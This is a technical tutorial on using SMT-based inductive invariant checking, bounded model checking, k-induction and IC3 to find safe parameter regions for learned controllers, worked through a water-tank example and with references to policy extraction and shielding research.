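# Finding safe parameter regions for learned controllers with SMT-based invariant checking

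## What a safe parameter region is and what it takes to prove one

Parameter synthesis is a problem in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and machines mathematically. Given a model of a system with some constants left open and a property the system must have, the task is to find all values of those constants for which the property holds. *Parameter Synthesis with IC3* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2015) treats the constants as quantities that a designer does not yet know, with each choice of values defining a different system.

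The same problem comes up with learned controllers. A controller is the part of a machine that reads the machine's condition and picks its next action, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. Tuning or machine learning produces one set of numbers for it. Finding out which other sets would be just as safe is a separate and usually harder problem.

### A tank with one learned number

The water level x in a tank starts between 4 and 6 and must always stay between 1 and 9, inclusive. At every step, a controller compares x with a learned threshold p. If x is below p, a pump raises the level by 3; otherwise, a drain lowers it by 2. Levels are real numbers, so the tank may start at 4.5 as well as at 4.

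The level x is the *state* of this system, which changes from step to step. The threshold p is a *parameter*, whose value is left open when the engineer writes the model but stays the same throughout a run. A *setting* assigns a value to every parameter of the controller, which here is a single number, such as p = 5. The *closed loop* is the tank and the controller modeled together, because the controller's action moves the level and the level determines the next action. The *safety property* is the condition 1 ≤ x ≤ 9. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes safety properties in general as those under which a program never gets to a bad state. A state is *reachable* if some run from an allowed starting level arrives at it after finitely many steps.

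With p = 5 and a starting level of 5, the level goes 5, 3, 6, 4, 7, 5 and then repeats, so this run is safe. With p = 7 and a starting level of 4, it goes 4, 7, 5, 8, 6, 9, 7 and then repeats the last five values. This run is also safe, and because the cycle includes 5 and 6, so are runs from those levels. But with p = 7 and a starting level of 5.5, the level goes 5.5, 8.5, 6.5, 9.5, and the tank overflows on the third step. An engineer who tested p = 7 only from whole-number starting levels would never see a violation, however long the tests ran.

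### Covering every run with three checks

A proof has to cover infinitely many starting levels and runs with no end. The standard device for this is an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains the initial states, is closed under every step and contains no unsafe state. Write I(x) for the formula that describes the initial states, T(x, x′) for the one that relates a level x to the next level x′, and P(x) for the safety property. A formula ψ(x) describes an inductive invariant if three conditions hold for all values of x and x′:

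- start: I(x) ⇒ ψ(x)
- step: ψ(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ⇒ ψ(x′)
- safety: ψ(x) ⇒ P(x)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⇒ means "implies". The start condition ensures that a run begins inside ψ, and the step condition keeps it there. The safety condition excludes unsafe states from ψ, so a run of any length never reaches one.

For p = 5, ψ can be 3 ≤ x < 8, which contains the initial levels 4 to 6. When 3 ≤ x < 5, the pump runs and the next level is at least 6 and below 8. When 5 ≤ x < 8, the drain runs and the next level is between 3 and 6. Both ranges are inside ψ, so the level never leaves ψ. Every level in ψ is between 1 and 9, so p = 5 is safe forever.

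*Verification modulo theories* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) points out that the set of reachable states is itself an inductive invariant and lies inside all the others. For p = 5, that smallest invariant is 3 ≤ x < 8, but the looser set 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 passes the same three checks. Any formula that passes the checks is enough, so nobody has to compute the reachable states, which can be infinitely many and hard to describe. A formula that is true in every reachable state can still fail the checks. With p = 5 the level never equals 10, yet "x ≠ 10" fails the step condition, because 12 satisfies it and the drain takes 12 to 10.

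### From one setting to a region

To reason about all thresholds at once, leave p in the formulas as an unknown. A *parametric transition system* is a tuple (U, X, I, T), in which U is the set of parameters, X the set of state variables, I a formula for the initial states and T a formula for the steps. Both formulas may mention the parameters. For the tank:

- U = {p} and X = {x}
- I is 4 ≤ x ≤ 6
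- T is (x < p ∧ x′ = x + 3) ∨ (x ≥ p ∧ x′ = x − 2)

The variable x has a primed copy x′, but p does not, because the threshold does not change during a run. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) similarly treats a parameter as an additional input that stays constant during execution. Substituting a number for p gives an ordinary transition system.

A *safe region* is a set of settings under each of which the safety property holds in every reachable state. The single setting p = 5 is a safe region, and so is the interval 4 ≤ p ≤ 5. The invariant 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 proves the interval safe. If x < p, then x is below 5 and the next level is below 8. If x ≥ p, then x is at least 4 and the next level is at least 2. This argument uses only the two ends of the interval, so it covers every threshold between them. In general, the proof adds a formula R(p) for the candidate region as a conjunct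 to the left-hand side of each of the three conditions, which must then hold for all p as well as all x and x′. The invariant may also mention the parameter. For example, the set p − 2 ≤ x < p + 3, which shifts with the threshold, also works here.

Whether a setting is safe doesn't depend on the other settings in the region, so any part of a safe region is safe, and so is the union of two safe regions. There is therefore a largest safe region, the *exact region*, which contains every safe setting and is called optimal in the literature. The tank's exact region is 3 ≤ p ≤ 6, as shown in a later section. Proving that a region is exact requires an invariant for the settings inside it, which shows they are safe, and a violation for every setting outside it, such as the run from 5.5 at p = 7.

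### What the solver decides

Checking the three conditions by hand is feasible for a tank but not for most real controllers. An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that can check them. It takes a formula over numbers and other data and decides whether any values make the formula true. Monniaux (2008), in *A Quantifier Elimination Algorithm for Linear Real Arithmetic*, describes the two possible outcomes as "not satisfiable" or a *model*, an assignment of numbers to the variables that makes the formula true.

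To prove that something always holds, one asks the solver for an exception. For the step condition over the region 4 ≤ p ≤ 5, the query is

4 ≤ p ≤ 5 ∧ 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 ∧ T ∧ (x′ < 1 ∨ x′ > 9).

The solver returns "not satisfiable", which proves the condition for infinitely many pairs of level and threshold. Widening the region to 4 ≤ p ≤ 7 makes the query satisfiable, for example with p = 7, x = 6.5, x′ = 9.5.

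Most solvers split the work between two parts, as Cimatti and colleagues explain. One part ignores the arithmetic and picks which constraints in the formula to treat as true. The other checks whether any numbers satisfy all of them. In the query above, the first part might pick p ≤ 5, x < p, x′ = x + 3 and x′ > 9. No numbers satisfy all four, because the first three force x′ below 8. The solver then adds a clause to the formula that rules out these four being true together, and tries again until it finds a combination that works or runs out of combinations.

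How well this works depends on the kind of arithmetic. *Linear real arithmetic* consists of formulas built from linear inequalities over real variables, such as 2x − 3p ≤ 7. It allows multiplication by a constant but not products of two unknowns. SMT-LIB's *Logics*, the catalogue of formula classes that solver developers share, labels the quantifier-free part QF_LRA and the version with products QF_NRA. The tank model is linear even with p unknown, because p only appears in a comparison with x. If the drain removed p·x instead of 2, the model would be linear for each fixed p but nonlinear once p became an unknown. This change from linear to nonlinear causes much of the later difficulty with parameter regions.

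One more operation is necessary, because a query about p and x concerns levels as well as thresholds, and the engineer wants a condition on thresholds alone. *Quantifier elimination* rewrites "there is an x such that ..." as an equivalent formula without x. Suppose the question is for which thresholds the pump can run on the very first step:

there is an x with 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 and x < p, which is equivalent to p > 4.

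The oldest method for linear formulas, Fourier-Motzkin elimination, eliminates x by pairing each lower bound on x with each upper bound. Here the only lower bound is 4 and the upper bounds are 6 and p, so the pairs give 4 ≤ 6, which is always true, and 4 < p. Geometrically, the method projects a shape in the (p, x) plane onto the p axis. "For all x" statements can be handled the same way after a double negation. In Monniaux's example, "for all x, if x ≥ y then x ≥ 3" reduces to y ≥ 3.

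The pairing is also the method's weakness, because ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds produce a hundred new inequalities, and eliminating the next variable starts from those. *Quantifier Elimination Meets Treewidth* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the worst-case complexity as doubly exponential in the number of eliminated variables, but notes that newer divide-and-conquer methods reduce this to a single exponential when all the quantifiers are existential ("there is"). For polynomials, the leading method is doubly exponential in the total number of variables, including those that are kept.

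### Controllers with many numbers

Unlike the tank's controller, which holds one number, a neural-network controller, or policy, holds many. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming values by constants, adds further constants and then applies an activation function. The usual activation is *ReLU*, which returns max(z, 0), so it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi gives a very small example, the network max(0, 2x + 1), which returns 7 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −1. The constants 2 and 1 are its *weights* (some authors call the added constants biases), and a setting of a network controller assigns a value to every weight. A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and one output has 65 weights. ReLU can be expressed in linear real arithmetic, since y = max(z, 0) means that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or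 z < 0 and y = 0. But when both the weights and the inputs are unknown, the network multiplies unknowns together, which linear arithmetic does not allow.

### Why one verified setting may not be enough

A proof that a controller is safe at p = 5 does not show that it is safe at p = 4.6. If the proof covers the region 4 ≤ p ≤ 5, a technician who wants p = 4.6 only needs to check that it lies in that range.

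Further training raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) observe that even a well-meant update can damage a model's existing behaviour, so regulators or internal auditors need the whole evaluation repeated. That is often impractical because of the cost or delay, or because nobody has access to the old training data any more. They compute a certified region around the current parameters and move any proposed update to the nearest point inside it. They note that a region containing only the current parameters is trivially valid but prevents any update. Their guarantee concerns a model's average score on a task and involves no feedback loop. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) apply the same technique to controllers. After each training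 step, they project the weights onto a set that they have proved safe for the closed loop.

Hardware can alter a stored number, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that when a weight is stored once and read in many places, an error in it affects all of them together. A safe region does not guarantee safety under such drift, even if the parameters stay inside the region, because the definition assumes they are constant during the run. For example, suppose a system starts at x = 0, moves by x′ = p − x, and must keep x between −1 and 1. For any constant p from 0 to 1, the state alternates between 0 and p, so the whole interval is a safe region. If p instead switches between 1 and 0 at every step, the state goes 0, 1, −1, 2, and the property fails on the third step.

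The tank does not have this problem for thresholds between 4 and 5, because the two-line proof with 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 covers a single step and does not rely on p staying the same on the next one. An invariant that does not mention the parameter therefore still holds when the parameter drifts within the region, but one that changes with the parameter may not. Lechner and colleagues need the stronger guarantee because their controllers draw new weights at every step.

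### Regions of parameters, of states and of inputs

Much of the verification literature also computes "safe regions", but often these are regions of something other than parameters. The tank example shows how much the answers can differ.

| Question | Fixed | Varies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thresholds keep the tank safe from every allowed start? | starting levels 4 to 6 | p | 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 |
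| From which starting levels does the tank stay safe for ever? | p = 7 | the starting level | only the whole numbers 1 to 9 |
| For which readings does the controller's next action keep the level in bounds? | p = 7 | one reading from 1 to 9 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 6 and 7 ≤ x ≤ 9 |

The closed loop is unsafe at p = 7, even though the controller acts correctly on seven eighths of the range, as the last row shows. The pump overfills the tank only when the level is between 6 and 7. But every step changes the level by a whole number, so its fractional part stays the same, and any start that is not a whole number eventually brings the level into that gap. Correct single decisions on most inputs therefore do not prove that the closed loop is safe, and neither answer at p = 7 shows which other thresholds would be safe.

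*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It separates stepwise methods, which check a single decision of the policy over a set of inputs, from multi-step methods, which follow the closed loop from a set of initial states. Both kinds verify a trained policy with fixed weights. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) is closer in vocabulary, because it computes large regions rather than checking a given one. These regions are balls of network inputs that contain no adversarial example, again for one fixed network.

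Some parameter regions contain the settings that training can reach, which may include unsafe ones. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a method that computes such a region by keeping an interval for every weight during training. Each interval is wide enough to contain any value that training could have produced if up to k examples in the dataset had been different. If the region formed by these intervals lies inside a safe region, every one of those training runs ends in a safe setting.

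## Choosing a controller form and writing the model

A model that is linear when its parameters are fixed can become nonlinear when they are unknown, as with the drain that removes p·x. Whether this happens depends on the formula the controller uses to compute its action. An engineer who wants a safe parameter region should settle this before training the controller.

### Which controllers stay linear

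The table below assumes a linear *plant* (the controlled system without its controller), such as x′ = x + u, where u is the action.

| Controller form | Example | Parameters | Linear in states and parameters together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and offset | u = q if x < p, otherwise −2 | p, q | yes |
| Decision tree with learned split points | u = 3 if x₁ < p₁, otherwise 0 if x₂ < p₂, otherwise −2 | p₁, p₂ | yes |
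| Gain | u = k·(5 − x) | k | no, because of k·x |
| ReLU network with fixed weights | u = 2·ReLU(5 − x) + q | q | yes, with two cases per ReLU |
| Network whose weights are the parameters | u = v·ReLU(w·x + b) | v, w, b | no, because of v·w·x |

Thresholds appear only in comparisons and offsets only in sums, so neither multiplies the state. Suppose the tank's pump raises the level by q instead of 3, and both q and the threshold p are left open. The invariant 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 proves that every setting with p ≥ 3, q ≥ 0 and p + q ≤ 9 is safe. If x is below p, the next level is at least x and less than p + q. Otherwise, the next level is at least p − 2 and at most 7.

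A decision tree is a nest of such comparisons with an action at each end point, or *leaf*. Its split points and the constant actions at its leaves can be parameters. The model becomes nonlinear if a split compares a·x₁ + x₂ with a number, where a is an open parameter, or if a leaf returns k·x instead of a constant.

A look-up table works in the same way. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems*, divide the state space into cells and use an SMT solver to find one constant input for each. They argue that sensors and control hardware have finite resolution anyway. The solver searches for the inputs and an inductive invariant together, so a successful search produces both the controller and its proof. However, it produces only one safe table, not the set of all safe tables.

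Gains are less convenient because they multiply the tank's level. The controller u = k·(5 − x) pushes the level x towards 5, and it expands to 5k − k·x, which contains the product k·x. Much of control engineering uses gains, and a later section covers how to solve models that contain such products.

A ReLU network with fixed weights is linear on each side of every ReLU's zero point, but n ReLUs can give up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which a separate section covers. The parameters can be outside the network, like the offset q in the table, or they can be the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds. For example, if b and c are the parameters in u = 2·ReLU(3x + b) + c, the action is 6x + 2b + c when 3x + b is positive and c otherwise. Both cases and the condition that separates them are linear in x, b and c. The network with 65 weights in the previous section has 17 biases, so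 an engineer could use those 17 as parameters and stay within linear arithmetic.

### How free weights raise the degree

Now let all the weights be unknown, starting with the smallest example, u = v·ReLU(w·x + b). Where w·x + b is positive, the action is

u = v·w·x + v·b.

The first term contains two weights and the state, so it has degree 2 in the weights and degree 3 overall. Replacing x with a known number makes the question linear for a gain, whose term is k·x, but leaves it nonlinear for a network, because v·w·x still contains the product v·w.

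Each further layer adds one to the degree because it multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own unknown weights. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the first layer's outputs have the form w₁·x + b₁, which has degree 1 in the weights. A network with L layers of free weights, counting the output layer, therefore produces terms of degree L in the weights, or L + 1 with the state included. The 65-weight network has L = 2, and with all 16 hidden units on, its output contains 32 terms of the form v·w·x and 16 of the form v·b.

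Naming intermediate results does not help much. With h = w·x + b and u = v·h, each equation has only one product, but it is still a product of unknowns.

Unrolling the closed loop over several steps raises the degree again. With x′ = x − k·x, the state after n steps is (1 − k)ⁿ·x, which has degree n in k. The step condition for an inductive invariant relates only two consecutive states, so its degree stays that of a single step.

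### Writing the model

The tank model so far has no disturbance. Suppose now that rain and leaks change the level by up to 0.5 in either direction at every step. A complete model is:

- variables: the level x, the threshold p and the disturbance d
- start: 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ 0 ≤ p ≤ 10
- step: p′ = p ∧ −0.5 ≤ d ≤ 0.5 ∧ ((x < p ∧ x′ = x + 3 + d) ∨ (x ≥ p ∧ x′ = x − 2 + d))
- safety: 1 ≤ x ≤ 9

The equation p′ = p is for tools that don't support parameters directly. In these tools, the threshold becomes a state variable that can start at any value in its range, and the equation keeps it constant after that. Without the equation, the solver could choose a new threshold at every step, and the result would apply to a controller whose threshold changes over time.

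No equation determines d, so the solver may choose any value in its range at each step. A safe threshold must keep the level safe for all these choices. The disturbance shrinks the exact region from 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 to 3.5 ≤ p ≤ 5.5. For p in the smaller interval, 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 is still an inductive invariant, because the pump takes the level to less than p + 3.5, which is at most 9, and the drain takes it to no less than p − 2.5, which is at least 1. If p is above 5.5, some starting level between 5.5 and 6 is below the threshold, and the pump with d = 0.5 takes it over 9. If p is below 3.5, the drain can bring the level to at least p but under 3.5, and draining again with d = −0.5 takes it under 1.

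Sensor error can be modeled the same way. If the sensor reading can be off by e, the controller compares x + e with p, and this comparison is still linear.

Every variable should have bounds. The bounds on p define which settings to check, and those on d define which disturbances the controller may face. Bounds on the state should be loose enough to allow the violation that the engineer is looking for. If the step formula also required 1 ≤ x′ ≤ 9, the model would contain no overflow. At p = 7, the pump takes a level of 6.8 to at least 9.3 whatever the disturbance, so a run that reached 6.8 would have no next step, and the solver would report that p = 7 is safe. A later section describes how to notice this and similar mistakes.

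The plant model must also move in discrete steps, whereas physics usually supplies differential equations. The simplest conversion adds the rate of change times the length of a step, so a cart's position after 0.02 seconds is its old position plus 0.02 times its speed. The controller acts once per step, and the proof covers only the start and end of each step. This is enough for the tank if the pump and the drain work steadily, because the level then moves in one direction during a step and is highest and lowest at the two ends. A swinging load, however, could cross a limit and come back within a step. *Near Optimal Control With Reachability and Safety Guarantees* (Verdier, Babuška and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by designing a brake controller with steps of a thousandth of a second and then verifying it against the original continuous equations. It leaves for future work the opposite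 mismatch, between those continuous equations and a digital controller that acts only at intervals.

### Replacing a trained network with a tree

If the controller is already a trained network, an engineer can look for a simpler controller that behaves similarly and analyse that one. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with a method called VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the network. In each round, VIPER runs the current tree in the environment, records which action the network would have taken in each state the tree visits, and trains a new tree on all the data collected so far. After several rounds it keeps the best tree. VIPER also samples states in proportion to how much reward the worst possible action there would lose, so the tree learns most from the states where a mistake would do the most harm.

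The resulting trees have fewer than 1,000 nodes and match the network's performance on three tasks: Atari Pong with object positions instead of pixels, a toy version of Pong, and cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. For toy Pong, both the game and the tree are piecewise linear. Bastani and colleagues used an SMT solver to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps (40 with their constants), which would mean the player never loses.

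The solver found a counterexample, although the tree had a perfect score in play. The researchers got their proof after making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the tree. Their cart-pole safety proof is much weaker because it covers only ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the motion.

Trees can also be too large for region finding. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Each internal node has a split point, so freeing every split point would give thousands of parameters, and quantifier elimination slows down steeply as variables are added. Freeing a few split points and fixing the rest is more realistic. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024),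 VIPER works only when the controller picks from a finite list of actions.

### What a proof about the replacement covers

A proof about the tree applies to the network only if the two agree in every state that matters. Researchers usually measure agreement on a sample. The multi-agent study, for example, counts how often the tree and network choose the same action on 20,000 recorded states held out from training. Even when the two agree on nearly all of the sample, the network can still act unsafely in a state where they differ.

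Suppose a network controls the tank exactly like the threshold p = 5, except that it also runs the pump at levels between 6 and 6.1. The threshold is provably safe, and the network agrees with it on 98.75% of levels drawn uniformly from 1 to 9. But from a starting level of 5.05, the network takes the level to 3.05, 6.05 and then 9.05, and the tank overflows.

Agreement with the original policy is also a poor guide to performance. In a small decision problem constructed by Bastani and colleagues, a policy that copies the original almost everywhere earns no reward, while one that differs from it much more often earns nearly as much as the original. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a single tree matched a far larger random forest when both ran a simulated grid, but it failed to prevent an overload spike in one scenario. The study recommends treating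 the tree as a candidate controller and adding safeguards before deployment.

The simplest way to make the proof apply to the deployed controller is to deploy the tree and discard the network. Ordinary tests will then show any loss of performance. Another way is to convert the network into a tree that computes the same function, as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does, so that a proof about the tree also covers the network. This tree is larger than an approximate one because it has to reproduce every distinction the network makes, including those irrelevant to safety.

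### Replacing a policy with a formula

Verdier and colleagues start from a learned braking policy stored as a table of 961 grid points over vehicle speed and wheel speed. Most of its surface is flat, at either the minimum or the maximum braking torque, with a steep slope between the two. They therefore replace the whole table with one formula:

u = k₁·x₁ + k₂·x₂ + k₀, cut off at the minimum and maximum torque.

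Here x₁ is the vehicle's speed, x₂ is the wheel's speed, and the three constants come from linear regression on the slope. The cut-offs are piecewise linear, but k₁ and k₂ are gains, so only k₀ could be a parameter without creating products of variables.

The tyre force in their vehicle model is far from linear, so they used dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas. A genetic algorithm proposed functions that could serve as a proof. Such a function must be at most zero in every initial state and positive on the edge of the safe set, and it must keep falling until the car has nearly stopped. dReal checked each proposal and returned states where the proposal failed, and the algorithm used those states in the next round. Five of eight runs found a valid proof, in 51 to 316 minutes.

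The proof covers only the formula, and guarantees that it slows a car braking from up to 90 km/h on wet asphalt to 5 km/h within 100 metres. In simulation from 90 km/h, the car took 81.8 metres with the formula and 90 metres with locked wheels. The researchers chose the 100-metre limit in advance and say a tighter limit would increase the solving time. They compare the formula with locked wheels but not with the table it replaced, so it is unclear how much performance is lost by using the formula.

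### Learning a tree from the start

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains decision trees directly, without training a network first. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error for a reward, and then uses failed proofs to improve the trees. The verifier represents a set of states as boxes. At each step, it cuts the boxes along the tree's splits so that every piece has a single action, then moves each piece forward. If a piece leaves the safe set, the method goes back several steps and starts half of the next training episodes from the region that led to the failure.

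On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, against a target of 200. Two rounds of training with the failure regions matched ten rounds without them. On a task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every allowed starting position.

High reward was a poor sign of safety here too. None of the cart-pole trees with nearly maximal reward had a proof for all 200 steps, and one had a proof for only 27. The boxes slightly overestimate where the system can go, so a missing proof does not show that the pole falls. A finished proof is reliable but covers only 200 steps, whereas an inductive invariant covers a run of any length. König and colleagues also have to verify every new candidate from scratch. With a safe region for the split points, they could accept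 any candidate with the same tree structure and split points inside that region.

A decision tree can describe the safe states instead of the controller. In *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers*, Neider and Markgraf (2019) treat control as a game between the controller and a hostile environment. They look for a *winning set* of safe states. This set contains all initial states, no environment move leaves it, and the controller always has at least one move that stays inside it. A winning set is an inductive invariant that leaves the controller's choice of move open. A learning algorithm proposes a set as a decision tree, the solver Z3 checks the conditions in linear integer arithmetic, and each failure becomes a new training example.

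If some decision tree describes a winning set, the method finds such a tree after finitely many rounds; otherwise it may run forever. The controller only has to choose moves that stay in the set. It does not have to match the behavior of an existing network.

For the tank without disturbances, 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 is a winning set. Pumping keeps the level in this set when x is at most 6, and draining does when x is at least 3. Between 3 and 6, the controller can do either. Every threshold from 3 to 6 therefore picks an allowed move at every level in the set, so this one winning set proves all of those thresholds safe.

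### When the environment model is learned as well

All of these proofs need a model of the plant. Marzari and colleagues state that closed-loop verification requires either known dynamics or a conservative approximation of them. If nobody has equations for the plant, the obvious substitute is a second neural network trained on recorded data, but then the solver has to deal with two networks instead of one.

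In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu learn a formula instead. Their system, VELM, uses *symbolic regression*, which searches expressions built from arithmetic operations, sines and cosines for one that fits the data. VELM then measures the formula's largest error ε on the recorded steps and lets the true next state lie anywhere within ε of the prediction. This error band has the same role as the disturbance d in the tank model.

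A wider error band leaves a smaller safe region. If a learned tank model can be wrong by ε at each step, the exact region is 3 + ε ≤ p ≤ 6 − ε. With an error of 1, only thresholds from 4 to 5 are left, and with an error above 1.5 there are none. Restricting the learned formula to linear expressions keeps the solver's task easy but usually gives a larger ε. VELM instead allows nonlinear expressions, and its learned cart-pole model contains sines and products, which linear real arithmetic cannot express.

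VELM also simplifies the controller by approximating the network with a linear formula whose gains and offset change at every time step. It adjusts these values until a reachability tool proves the formula safe on the learned model for the whole task. The network still controls the system by default, but a *shield* checks each action it outputs. If the action could lead out of the states that the proof covers, the shield uses the linear controller instead. In a car-following task, the network would have crashed into the car ahead without the shield.

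The proof thus covers the linear controller and the shielded network, but not the network alone. It also depends on the learned model. If the true next state falls outside the error band with probability less than δ at each step, Wang and Zhu prove that the system is safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, this bound is about 82%. The band comes from recorded data, so the next state can fall outside it in situations the data doesn't cover. When VELM observes such a step, it learns a new model.

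On ten control tasks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps during training than SPICE, an earlier shielding method that uses a neural model of the environment. VELM's first round of training has no shield, because there is no model yet. Its shield intervened in 12% of cart-pole steps, compared with 81% for SPICE. In most tasks, the reward was about as high as with unrestricted training. The exception was a seven-variable model of a molecular network, where the shield intervened 49% of the time and the reward fell. On average, building the shields took 28% of the running time and learning the models took 9%.

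These tasks are small. *Learning to Undo* (2025) cautions that methods of this kind depend on finding a tractable formula, which may not be possible in very random or large environments. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for training environment models with formal analysis in mind from the start, but it is a position paper and offers no such model for a large system. VELM's linear controllers are also a poor starting point for a safe region because they have so many constants. With four state variables, one action and 200 steps, such a controller has 1,000 constants, of which 800 are gains that multiply the state.

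## Proving the invariant for one fixed setting

Once the model is written and every parameter has a value, the solver can check whether a formula is an inductive invariant, but someone has to find the formula first. For the tank with one threshold, the safety property 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 passed the step check itself, so no other formula was needed. Griggio (2015) notes in *Exploiting SMT for Verification of Infinite-State Systems* that a safety property typically fails this check, so the proof needs a stronger formula.

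Three methods automate the work, and it makes sense to start with bounded model checking, which only looks for violations. Next is k-induction, which uses almost the same formulas to attempt a proof, and last is IC3, which builds an invariant piece by piece.

### A tank with two modes

Suppose the controller remembers whether it is filling or draining the tank:

- In fill mode, the level rises by 3 at each step, and the controller switches to drain mode if the new level is at least 6.
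- In drain mode, the level falls by 2, and the controller switches to fill mode if the new level is at most 3.

A state now consists of a mode and a level, and the setting is the pair of switching levels, 6 and 3. The tank starts in fill mode with 4 ≤ x < 6, and the level must again stay between 1 and 9. From 5, the level goes to 8, 6, 4, 2 and back to 5, and the cycle repeats.

The property 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 is not inductive here. Level 8 in fill mode satisfies it, but the next level is 11. Level 2 in drain mode also satisfies it, but the next level is 0. No real run reaches either state, but the formula allows both.

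### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking asks the solver for a run of exactly k steps that starts in an allowed state and ends in an unsafe one. With sᵢ for the state after i steps, the query is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ).

The engineer starts with k = 0 and increases k until the solver finds a run or time runs out. For the earlier tank with a single threshold at p = 7, the solver returns "not satisfiable" for k = 0, 1 and 2. At k = 3 it finds a run that overflows, such as the one starting from 5.5. Each query covers all starting levels at once, and any run the solver finds is complete, so the engineer can replay it in a simulator.

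If a violation exists, checking some k will expose it. For the two-mode tank, every query is unsatisfiable, but a hundred such answers only prove that the first hundred steps are safe. Cimatti and colleagues point out that in a system with infinitely many states, there may be no step by which all reachable states have appeared.

### k-induction

The step check assumes one safe state and asks whether the next can be unsafe. k-induction assumes k safe states in a row. For k = 2 the query is

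P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ ¬P(s₂).

The query doesn't restrict s₀ to the initial states, so s₀ can be any safe state. For the two-mode tank, the query is unsatisfiable. The tank could overflow on the last step only if it were in fill mode above level 6 at s₁. But s₁ is the result of a step, and after a step the tank is in fill mode only if the level is below 6. Similarly, the level could fall below 1 only if the tank were in drain mode below level 3 at s₁, but after a step it is in drain mode only if the level is above 3. The extra step excludes the two states that broke ordinary induction because no step leads to them.

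The proof also needs a base case, which uses bounded model checking to check that the first k states are safe. Here the tank starts at a level from 4 to just below 6, and its next level is from 7 to just below 9. All of these levels are safe. Together, the two results show that the tank always stays safe.

For some true properties, k-induction fails for every k. One is "x ≠ 10", the earlier example for the single threshold at p = 5. The drain can lower the level to 10 in steps of 2 from any higher even number, so for every k there is a run with k good states before the bad one.

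A common extension of k-induction requires all the states in the assumed run to be different. In a finite system, this guarantees that k-induction eventually finishes, because a run without repeats can't contain more states than the system has. The requirement doesn't help with the tank, since the levels 16, 14, 12 and 10 are already different.

### How IC3 builds an invariant

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, never writes out a run of many steps. According to Griggio, the name stands for "Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness". A *clause* is a set of simple conditions joined by "or". For example, "fill implies x < 6" is a clause because it means "not in fill mode, or x < 6".

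IC3 maintains a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ called *frames*. Kindermann, Junttila and Niemelä (2012), in *SMT-based Induction Methods for Timed Systems*, require four conditions of them, which amount to the following:

- F₀ describes the initial states.
- Each frame implies the next: Fᵢ ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁.
- A step from one frame leads into the next: Fᵢ ∧ T ⇒ F′ᵢ₊₁.
- Every frame implies the safety property: Fᵢ ⇒ P.

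The frame Fᵢ contains every state the system can reach in at most i steps. It usually also contains unreachable states, and IC3 gradually removes those that can lead to an unsafe state.

IC3 uses the solver to check whether a state in the last frame, Fₖ, can reach an unsafe state in one step. The query is Fₖ ∧ T ∧ ¬P′. If no state can, IC3 adds a new frame that at first contains only the safety property P. Otherwise, IC3 has a set s of states that lead to a violation, and it tries to remove s from Fₖ.

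**Blocking.** To remove s from a frame Fᵢ, IC3 must show that no state reachable in i steps is in s. It uses the *relative-induction query*

Fᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬s ∧ T ∧ s′,

which asks whether a state of the previous frame that is outside s can step into s. If the query is unsatisfiable and s contains no initial state, IC3 adds the clause ¬s to Fᵢ and to the frames between F₀ and Fᵢ. If it is satisfiable, the solver has found a predecessor of s, and IC3 must first block that predecessor one frame earlier. When such a chain gets back to an initial state, the property is false and the chain is the counterexample. For the single threshold at p = 7, for instance, the chain goes back from overflow to levels between 6 and 7, then to levels between 8 and 9, and then to starting levels between 5 and 6.

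Before adding ¬s, IC3 tries to generalise s by dropping conditions from its description, so that s covers more states. It keeps each change only if the relative-induction query stays unsatisfiable and s still contains no initial state. Kindermann and colleagues note that without this step, IC3 would exclude states one at a time.

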